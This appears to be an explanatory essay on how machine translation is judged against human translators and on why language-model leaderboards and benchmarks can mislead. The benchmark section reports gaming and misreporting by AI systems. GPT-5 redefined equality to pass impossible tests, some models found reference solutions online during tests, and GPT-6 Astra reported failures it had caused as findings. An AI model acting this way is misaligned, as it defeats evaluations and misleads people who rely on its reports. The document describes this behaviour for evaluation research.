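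WMT's 2019 procedure was a similar compromise, but raters saw only one sentence at a time. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* objects that they might forget earlier details and couldn't look ahead, which matters when a headline makes sense only after the first paragraph. To retest three 2019 claims that a machine had matched or beaten human translators, Toral gave raters the neighbouring source sentences and the full article. Professional translators preferred the human version for English into Russian by 42.3% to 34.4%, a significant difference. They also preferred it for English into German, by 36.9% to 34.9%, but that difference was not significant.

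*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) found that showing the entire document on the screen improved agreement on document scores but made the work considerably slower. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, professionals rated smaller chunks instead because annotating full documents was "cumbersome".

Rating whole documents is a fair test of a claim to match professional translators, even for a system like Combo-6 that translated each sentence separately, because translators and their customers read the whole article. Whether such a system uses the same name twice is partly luck, which is a problem when comparing two of them. Rating isolated sentences can be unfair to human translators, as Popel and colleagues note. If a translator moves a detail from one sentence to the next, a rater who sees only one of them will think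 that something is missing or made up.

### Testing pronouns and word choice directly

The obvious remedy is a system that translates several adjacent sentences at once. *English-Czech Systems in WMT19* (2019) describes one that the Prague team built for the 2019 contest. It matched the 2018 system's scores on single sentences but scored slightly lower on whole articles. According to the survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a main obstacle to such systems has been the shortage of whole translated documents to train them on.

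Overall scores may also miss an improvement in pronoun translation, because pronouns are a small share of the words in a text. *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a system working on two sentences at a time was 33.9 percentage points more accurate on a pronoun test than one working on single sentences. The paper warns that BLEU for a whole test set might not reveal such a gain.

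The usual tool for measuring it is a contrastive test, in which a system has to pick the right translation over one that is wrong only in context. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, used one for English into French. An item works like this:

1. The first English sentence mentions a river, and the second is "It feels great to finally see it."
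2. The test supplies a French version of the first sentence, with "rivière", a feminine noun.
3. The system chooses between two French versions of the second sentence, one with "la" for "it" and one with "le". Only "la" agrees with "rivière".
4. A companion item uses "fleuve", a masculine word for river, which makes "le" correct.

A system that ignores the first sentence will choose the same pronoun both times and get half of the items right. Other items test consistency. A system that translates "attack" as "attaque" in the first sentence should not switch to "assaut" in the second.

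Ataee and colleagues gave each item twice, swapping the order of the options the second time, in case a model favoured whichever came first. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 97% on pronouns and 96% on word choice when they told it to reason step by step. The system that the test's creators built in 2018 scored 72% and 57%, and the best earlier results that Ataee and colleagues found were 83% and 68%.

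Newer contrastive tests cover more phenomena and offer more wrong answers. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes items on gender, formality, noun endings and missing verbs. In the missing-verb items, an English reply such as "I did" must be translated with a full verb. Each item has four to eight wrong options, so guessing succeeds at most 20% of the time.

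Recognising the right pronoun is easier than producing it, and Ataee and colleagues cite earlier work in which contrastive scores did not necessarily match translation quality. Their test items are also only two sentences long, so they do not cover names that may recur after several pages.

Another test is to change the context and see whether the translation changes with it. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) replaced the noun that a pronoun refers to with one of a different gender. A model that uses the context should then change the pronoun. The wider research on nine language models found that context improved their translations in general, but not their translation of pronouns.

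### Does the gap remain for models that read whole documents?

In some languages, human translations are still better than a language model's. Raters for *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) judged 100 medical documents in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, and scored the human translations significantly higher for both medical accuracy and fluency. But models have little Tetun text to train on, and the raters did not also judge isolated sentences, so the difference may have nothing to do with context.

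*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how context affects judgments of translation quality. Ten professional translators judged English news, social media posts and fiction translated into Korean, a language in which the right wording often depends on earlier sentences. They highlighted errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 89.6 and the human translation 89.2 when passages were shown in isolation, compared with 92.0 and 91.8 when they were shown in whole documents. Neither difference between Gemini and the human translation was statistically significant, so showing the whole document did not restore a lead for the human translation.

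That would be good evidence that the gap had closed if the raters' scores reflected how well a document held together. To check, Kim and colleagues made inconsistent documents by taking each passage from a different translation. The average score was 86.9 for these and 86.1 for ordinary documents, and an equivalence test put the difference within three points. Raters marked about 2.3 errors per passage in both. Fourteen automatic metrics, eight of them designed for whole documents, also ranked the systems in the same order for both kinds of document.

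People could see the inconsistency when asked about it. Three raters compared pairs of extracts and picked the one that read like the work of a single translator, and they chose the ordinary document 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring method has no place for raters to record what they notice. Alternatively, the raters may have noticed the changes of style but not thought they made the translation worse.

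The mixed documents had shifts in names, terms and formality, but none of the pronoun errors that a single system makes, and the experiment covered one language pair. Even so, the result means that Gemini's tie with the human translator is little evidence about consistency. Raters who choose between two complete articles, as they did in Läubli and colleagues' 2018 study, can at least take consistency into account, but Kim and colleagues did not test that method.

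## How do machines compare with human translators now?

The best machine translation systems now often score higher than the human translations they are tested against. At WMT in November 2025, the human translation reached the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that people judged. The raters were professionals who judged whole documents, as critics of Microsoft's 2018 claim had recommended. What the result means depends on how the raters' judgments became scores and how the human translations were made.

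### Turning marked errors into a score

Raters in most recent tests mark errors instead of only giving an overall grade. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a professional highlights each error and gives it a type and a severity. The main types are accuracy (mistranslations, omissions and additions), fluency (grammar, spelling and punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, so a lower total is better.

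Suppose a German notice says that a hospital will close its emergency department on 3 May but keep its children's ward open. One system produces "The hospital will close on 3 May its emergency department", without a full stop.

| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the children's ward | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| Puts the date in an awkward place | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
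| Leaves out the full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

A second system translates the notice into perfect English but gives the wrong date, 13 May, so it has one major error and scores 5. A third gets every fact right but in clumsy English with six minor errors, so it scores 6 and ranks below the second. Most patients would prefer the third. The weights are a convention, but the marked errors stay on record, so the hospital could recalculate the totals with a heavier penalty for wrong dates.

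Freitag, Foster and colleagues made the case for MQM in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They asked professional translators to mark errors in the output of the best WMT 2020 systems for English into German and Chinese into English, with the full documents in view. The professionals' rankings were quite different from those of WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics based on neural language models also agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Developers had used crowd ratings to decide which metrics were good, so a metric that seemed poor because it disagreed with the crowd might have been right.

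MQM is slow because raters classify every error. WMT now mostly uses a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without classifying its type, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the marks to the score, so a rater could mark only one major error, the wrong date, and still give the notice a score as low as 30. But two raters who find the same errors may give very different scores.

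### WMT25

Participants submitted 36 of the 60 systems in the 2025 contest, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, including language models and popular online services. Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators judge translations for 15 of the 30 language pairs, using ESA for 13 pairs and MQM for the other two.

The organisers also looked for harder texts, because easy ones reveal little about which of two good systems is better. They used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well it will be translated, and chose texts with low predictions. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that even an early version translated over 90% of the training documents without major errors. If two rivals are both that good, a random sample of 500 documents will contain about 100 at most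 in which either makes a major error, though each of the others costs just as much to rate.

Scores on such texts do not show how often a system fails on ordinary ones. The selection may also favor the human translation, since texts that are hard for machines may be easy for a translator. This makes the human translation's results more surprising.

Kocmi and colleagues found that the human translation was best or tied for best in only 6 of the 15 language pairs. They counted translations as tied when their scores were too close to separate reliably. In the other nine pairs, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

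This is stronger evidence than the non-significant difference Microsoft reported in 2018, because too small a test can't explain a significant win for the machine.

However, the result has a weakness of its own, because many machines competed against one human translation. Suppose that 20 systems are exactly as good as the translator, and that each has a 2.5% chance of a significant win by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such win would be

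1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. The true figure would be lower because every comparison uses the same human scores, but a win by one machine out of many is less impressive than it sounds. Luck is a poor explanation for the results as a whole, though, because one system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well across many languages.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese company Tencent, would have won on the automatic rankings. It came first in all but one of them, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Its failure in Egyptian Arabic was an extreme case. When Kocmi and colleagues published the automatic rankings in August, they warned that these might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. They also said the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

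### Rating translations side by side

WMT's organisers used to drop systems with low automatic scores before the human evaluation, so a system that readers would have liked could be eliminated before anyone read its output. For 2026, they planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and decided not to publish preliminary automatic rankings. If there were too many entries, they might also drop the worst of those competing without limits on model size.

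The findings paper listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" means that raters see several translations of the same text together and mark the errors in each, the subject of *Contrastive ESA* (2026). "Dynamic" refers to how the organisers divide up the raters' time. Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of ratings needed to separate them, so giving every system the same number wastes effort on those that are plainly far behind. With dynamic sampling, the organisers can use early results to decide where more ratings would be useful.

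Seeing several translations at once can change a rater's verdict. In the article about Suning, for example, a rater would be more likely to notice that the edited human translation had dropped "recently" if a version that kept the word was beside it. Raters can also penalise the same mistake equally in every translation, which is difficult if they see the translations an hour apart.

Comparing translations side by side can also mislead judges. Small differences may seem more important than they are, as they did to the WMT judges in 2006. If four out of five translations contain the same mistake, the correct one may look wrong.

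*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods: ordinary MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations. Raters agreed more when using either side-by-side method, and these methods also revealed subtle errors that ordinary MQM had missed. All three methods ranked the systems stably, so side-by-side judging seems more likely to separate systems of similar quality than to reverse a clear ranking.

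WMT26 is less useful than the 2025 contest for comparing machines with human translators because of how its references were made. WMT encouraged translators to start from machine output and planned to have no human reference for many of its 23 language pairs. WMT (2026) specified in its instructions for the contest between automatic metrics that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that had been selected and reviewed automatically. A system that outscores such a reference has beaten another machine's translation, which a person may have corrected.

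### Automatic scores on the WMT26 texts

Systems at WMT26 also had to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone, keeping to a glossary or preserving a file format, and WMT counted failure to do so as a translation error. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere scored several systems on the WMT26 texts, using a language model as the judge. Google Translate got 68.2 out of 100 and Cohere's own model got 83.6. The instructions may be one reason for Google Translate's low score. On an older test set, scored with a metric from the COMET family, the two were almost level at 80.8 and 80.6. On a separate test of following a glossary, Google Translate scored 38.1 and Cohere's model 89.7. Someone who pasted a plain paragraph into both programs would not see this difference. Kocmi also helps to organise WMT, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

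The WMT26 metrics contest measured how closely automatic scores followed human ones. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's latest translation models, reproduces the official figures for eight translation directions. The first column below shows how well each method's scores matched human scores for different translations of the same passage, and the second shows how well it ranked whole systems. A perfect result in either column would be 1.

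| Automatic method | Type | Passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Language model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | A version of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET22 | Learned metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

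The two language models were the best judges, and neither needed a reference translation. More surprisingly, the two overlap measures ranked whole systems better than the newer COMET metrics did. This may be because developers now use COMET metrics to train systems and choose outputs, but the figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Zheng and colleagues also used language models to score current systems on texts from 20 of the WMT26 language pairs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on their main measure with 92.6 out of 100, but it was also one of the two judges behind that measure. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash practically tied at 83.5. GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed in the same order on both measures, so favouritism by the DeepSeek judge can't be the only reason for DeepSeek's high score. The researchers did not score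 a human translation in the same way, so these figures compare machines only with each other.

People now find it hard to choose between good translations. The Tencent team asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 texts, in Chinese and English. English translation experts then revised these scores, and the team averaged the revised scores to create a standard. On average, an annotator agreed with the standard about which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time (guessing would give about 50%). Tencent's automatic judge agreed with it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The annotators should have had an advantage, since the standard was based on their own scores.

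One person's preference between two competent translations of a single passage is therefore very weak evidence about which system is better. But an expert who finds a specific error, such as a wrong date in a hospital notice, has found a real fault regardless of which translation the other nine annotators prefer.

The automatic judge was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs on the same translation, compared with 15.6 points across the ten people. But this comparison unfairly favors the automatic judge, because a program can make the same mistake in all ten runs and still look reliable.

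A translation model can have a high average score and still make many errors. The previous Tencent model made at least one accuracy error in 56.0% of 5,000 samples from real use, and left something out or added something in 21.2%. The new model reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%. If the 43% applies to the same errors as the 56.0%, about 32% of the new model's translations still contain an accuracy error, although its average score on these samples is 91.3 out of 100. The Tencent team counted these errors with its automatic judge, so the counts depend on what that judge labels as an error.

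### Specialist texts

WMT's main test avoids texts that require specialist knowledge, but outside researchers can add "test suites", which are sets of difficult items that all entrants translate. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), used a suite of hundreds of handmade items similar to exercises for student translators. The best systems often found natural Russian wording. Common errors included copying English word order and translating set phrases too rigidly, as beginners do. The ranking was broadly similar to the official one, but some systems placed noticeably higher or lower.

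Translators of financial reports often rearrange information across sentences, so a test of financial translation needs to match whole sections with their translations instead of single sentences. Nakhlé, Dinarelli and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *DOLFIN*, from financial documents in five language pairs. It could distinguish models that use context from those that don't, and it exposed mistakes in financial language. However, it compares machines with each other, so it doesn't show whether a bank should prefer one to its usual translator.

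A legal translation can be right in one country and wrong in another. Austria and Germany share a language but have separate legal systems, so their contracts may need different terms. The programme for WMT26 included a test suite on legal terminology in different varieties of German. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them" is the organisers' paper on a separate terminology contest, and its title is its main finding. A law firm that already has a good glossary can do the harder part for the machine by supplying the terms.

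Game companies have translation requirements that hardly matter in news. A game's text contains placeholders, which the program replaces with things like a player's name, and a damaged formatting tag can break the game. The *Honor of Kings* team worked with Tencent's researchers on a human evaluation of game translations. Hy-MT3 scored 89.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.7 and GPT-5.5 88.6. Hy-MT3 got terminology wrong in 0.08% of samples and Gemini in 0.54%. The game team had also supplied training data for Hy-MT3 and helped to design the test, so the comparison is not independent. Still, it shows that two systems can have similar total scores even when one makes the error that matters most to the customer almost seven times as often.

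For literature, the scoring method can reverse the result. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared published human translations with the output of nine systems. When professional translators gave each translation an overall score, they preferred the human version about 94% of the time. Students who picked the best and worst translations preferred it about 82% of the time. But when students marked errors using MQM, the human version beat the best language models only about 42% of the time.

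MQM gives high scores to translations with few identifiable errors, which suits a hospital notice. A literary translator may depart from the literal meaning to preserve a joke or a character's voice, and a student with a list of error types may count this as a mistake, while dull but accurate prose loses few points. The models in that study are now old, so its percentages probably understate what current models can do, but the scoring method still has this problem.

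### What a human loss means

The human translation in a test is the work of particular people with a particular fee and deadline. If they were rushed, a machine's win shows that it can beat rushed work, which is useful to know because many customers buy such work, but it doesn't show that the machine would beat a careful translator with time to revise. The human translations in Microsoft's 2018 test varied so much in quality that the choice of translator could easily decide a close contest.

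Organisers could check this by commissioning a second translation from another agency, with more time and a specialist reviser. If the machine beat both translations, the quality of one translator would no longer be a convincing explanation. If it beat only the first, the result would reflect how the organisers bought that translation more than it reflected human ability.

A loss is even harder to interpret when the "human" translation began as machine output. Suppose an editor raises a machine draft's score from 80 to 85, while another system's translation scores 88. The editor's version scores lower, but the editor improved the first draft and might have improved the second translation too. A company deciding whether to keep its editors should compare each machine translation with an edited version of the same translation.

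WMT25 supports a limited claim of parity. For general texts in many language pairs, professional raters scored the best machine translations at least as highly as the organisers' human translations, even when they read whole documents. Kim and colleagues also found a tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human translation into Korean. That result supports the same claim, but it is little evidence that names and style stay consistent throughout.

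The claim does not extend to every language, as the medical translations into Tetun showed. It also doesn't extend to law, finance or medicine in the major languages, because WMT leaves those fields out and the finance and legal test suites mainly compare machines with each other. To support a claim of parity in law, researchers would have to give lawyers two unlabelled translations of the same contract, one by a machine and one by an experienced legal translator, and ask them to find the errors in both.

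## Why do experts disagree with leaderboards and benchmarks of language models?

The best-known ranking of language models also uses blind comparison, but its judges are visitors to the website, who choose their own questions and aren't asked to check the answers. Most benchmarks have no human judges, because a program compares each answer with a stored solution or runs tests on it. An expert who disagrees with such scores may mean that the scores are too high for every model, or that the wrong model is ranked first. A company choosing between two models only needs the order to be right, but one deciding whether to give a task to a model needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

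### How a voting leaderboard works

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched LMArena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. It collects votes in four steps:

1. A visitor types a prompt of any kind.
2. Two models answer side by side, with their names hidden.
3. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie.
4. The site reveals the names and records the vote.

Raw win percentages would be misleading, since some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a rating. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other:

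P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A has a rating of 1450 and model B has 1400, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.571

or 57%. A 50-point lead can be worth many places on the leaderboard, but voters would still prefer B's answer 43% of the time. Someone who tried both models on three prompts and picked the winner of at least two would choose B about 39% of the time, even with exactly the same taste as the average voter.

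Only the gaps between models' leaderboard ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave those gaps the same, so a rating can't show whether any of the models' answers are good enough to use.

Like any average, the ranking also depends on the mix of items, in this case the prompts visitors choose. A model that wins most of the votes on programming can still rank below a rival if few visitors ask about programming. LMArena publishes separate rankings for programming and other categories, which helps users whose work fits one of them.

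### What the votes reward

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, regardless of how carefully the visitor checked the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this matters by having graduate students judge a sample of the comparisons again, blind, using a search engine to check the facts. The students agreed with the original voters in roughly 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%, so the voters did nearly as well as more careful judges.

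However, that check compared GPT-4 Turbo only with two clearly weaker models. Voters would probably find it harder to judge between two strong models whose answers differ in one legal or medical detail.

Voters also like long answers and heavy formatting. In August 2024 LMArena tried to separate this preference from the rest by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

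The program estimates b and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model writes them, b is positive, and a model that always writes long answers loses some of its rating. LMArena adjusted for headings, lists and bold type in the same way, but length had by far the largest effect. Some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

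The adjustment is imperfect because longer answers sometimes cover more of the question. If strong models write more for this reason, the adjustment wrongly counts part of their quality as style. It also can't detect an answer that is short, plain and wrong.

### Choosing which version to publish

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) reported that LMArena let some companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

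A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result can raise its rating by luck alone. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5 / √3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6 rating points. The best of the 27 results will on average be two standard errors too high, so the company gains about 13 points without improving the model. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it could matter near the top of a leaderboard where ratings are close.

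Real differences between the versions matter more, because the company can pick the one that best suits voters' taste. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version reached second place. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it later.

Singh and colleagues also found that the companies with the most models on the site received the most data about what visitors ask and prefer. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test that imitates the leaderboard.

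LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that it had published this policy in 2024, and that companies which submitted more models naturally had more tests. It objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts instead of live votes, and that the paper undercounted open models. It also argued that any gain from selection was small and would fade as new votes arrived. The arithmetic above supports this argument for gains that come from luck. But new votes won't remove the advantage of a version tuned to please voters, because the new voters have the same tastes.

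After the Llama 4 episode, the site said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a customised model, and promised stricter rules. In May 2025 it made the style-adjusted ranking its default. Later that year it added a ranking based only on prompts it classes as expert-level. Someone who can write an expert question is more likely to be able to judge the answer, but the site still doesn't check whether they judged it carefully.

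### Why benchmark scores can be too high

A benchmark with fixed answers avoids the problem of voters' taste, but a model can still score well without being equally useful. One way is to have seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and test questions often end up there. If a model would normally solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a fifth of it, its score is

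0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

or 68%. If the leak helped every competitor equally, the order would not change, but one model may have memorised more than another.

Test writers used to be able to keep models from seeing the answers by writing new questions after training. But current models can search the web during the test, as Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*. Reiter cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked a site that held part of the test data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to discard several runs from its programming study, *Research Update* (2025), because the model had found the original programmer's solution online.

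Evaluators can check whether test material leaked into a model's training data by testing the model on newer material of the same kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a check with Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old that models know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the difference between the win rates doesn't measure the effect of prior knowledge, but Astra evidently did not depend entirely on that knowledge.

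A model can also pass a test without doing the task. Reiter describes an experiment with deliberately impossible programming tests, such as one requiring a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A model could pass only by cheating, for example by redefining "equals" so that every comparison is true. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases.

Weak tests can raise a model's score even when its answers don't try to exploit them. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of a coding benchmark, human reviewers found tests that covered too little of the task in 9.4% of the benchmark, while an automated review found them in 4.1%. OpenAI also notes that the task descriptions and tests don't always match, which can make scores too low because a model may do what the description asks and still fail.

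Benchmark tasks are often simpler than the work they represent. According to a Longterm Wiki summary, Brand and Burnham of the research group Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on "economic value" benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for success on them to indicate full automation. An employee often has to find the relevant files and work out what the client wants before starting, while a benchmark usually provides both.

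### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a direct comparison between expert judgment and benchmark scores, because experts can review the same code that the tests scored. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a change to the code). According to Epoch AI, one set of tests checks whether the patch fixes the problem and another checks whether everything else still works. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

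In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two software projects and passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to its project. Of the four that passed, only one failed to do its main job, but all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults.

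Although none out of 15 was acceptable as it stood, the patches could still have saved time. METR estimated that the four patches needed an average of 26 minutes' work each, while the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average over the whole set of problems. These estimates are rough, and because the study covered only one model, it can't show whether reviewers' judgments would change a ranking.

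METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is more informative about rankings. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project.) Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They were not told who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Based on the unadjusted averages, the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

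Nobody has tested the adjustment's assumption that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The models also had one disadvantage in the comparison: they got a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

Maintainer review changed the models' ranking less than their overall pass rates, but the test scores were a poor guide to the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Many of its extra passes were working code of poor quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, about the same as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The test scores did not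 show this difference, which would have given a project that cares about readable code a reason to avoid GPT-5.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first test, in which one researcher tried to hand over his tasks and the models failed all of them. In October 2026 the group published a larger study with 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each of the six models got a workspace, one attempt and roughly the information a new employee would get.

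In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A model with that average can still fail every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Even if most of the work was sound, a colleague who relied on the conclusion would have been misled.

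In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, on Epoch AI's work in November. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores.

Strong models fail whole tasks partly because they must meet every requirement to complete one. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. A model that meets 65% of requirements, as the October leaders did, would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). A model that meets 82% would still complete only 14% of tasks. The two models would look almost equally bad if we counted completed tasks, but counting requirements would show that the better one leaves its human editor about half as many faults to fix.

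The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on it and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Their hand grades were level, but the hand grading also showed that neither model could be left to do the work alone.

Experts may disagree with leaderboards partly because aggregate scores average different skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down an earlier version of the index, on which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A buyer who needed a model for programming could have learned that from the benchmarks, without expert review.

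The hand-graded study is also limited because it covers only eleven tasks, all from one research group with its own house style. An organisation that wanted different charts might have graded the models differently.

### Experts' ratings of business advice

EuroExec, the benchmark of European business decisions on which BLEU failed to rank the models properly, is much larger. Arnal and colleagues had 47 experts write its 413 questions, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should include. Two experts graded every answer blind. They gave it a five-point score, averaged over five qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and marked it against the checklist. They also ranked the six answers to each question.

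Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 on the qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9%. The authors also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions, and these solved 92.4%.

The size of the gap between the human and model answers depends heavily on the measure. On the five-point scale, the human answers averaged 4.33 across all the questions and Fable 5's averaged 4.14. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for, which probably explains some of their lead in solved questions. Still, the graders ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

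The questions were also harder than a random sample of business problems. The researchers tested each question on Claude Haiku 4.5 before accepting it. If the model's answer met more than 60% of the checklist, the question's writer had to revise the question or the checklist. Writers needed about 30 attempts on average. The 56.9% therefore does not estimate how often Fable 5 gives good advice in ordinary use.

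In another study, people judged three of the same models on different work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the figures in the last column.

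| Model | EuroExec, average score (1–5) | EuroExec, solved | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 56.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 51.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 34.1% | 8.3% |

Experts don't share a single ranking that a benchmark could match. Both groups of judges put Fable 5 first, but they disagreed about the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-5.5's lead on EuroExec is far too large to be luck, but it applies only to written business advice.

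Even within EuroExec, the models' ranking depended on the questions, with Fable 5 coming second on the hardest 100. The 60% checklist pass mark also exaggerated some differences. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were 0.13 points apart on the five-point scale but 17 percentage points apart in questions solved, probably because many of their answers scored close to the pass mark.

### The case for scores

These studies give little support to the idea that benchmarks are meaningless, which METR explicitly rejects. In METR's study, the models with the lowest test scores also did worst in the maintainers' reviews. In Epoch AI's October study, open-weight models, which generally trail on benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

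Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. A model that does well on science questions will usually do well at programming too, so a general score helps predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested.

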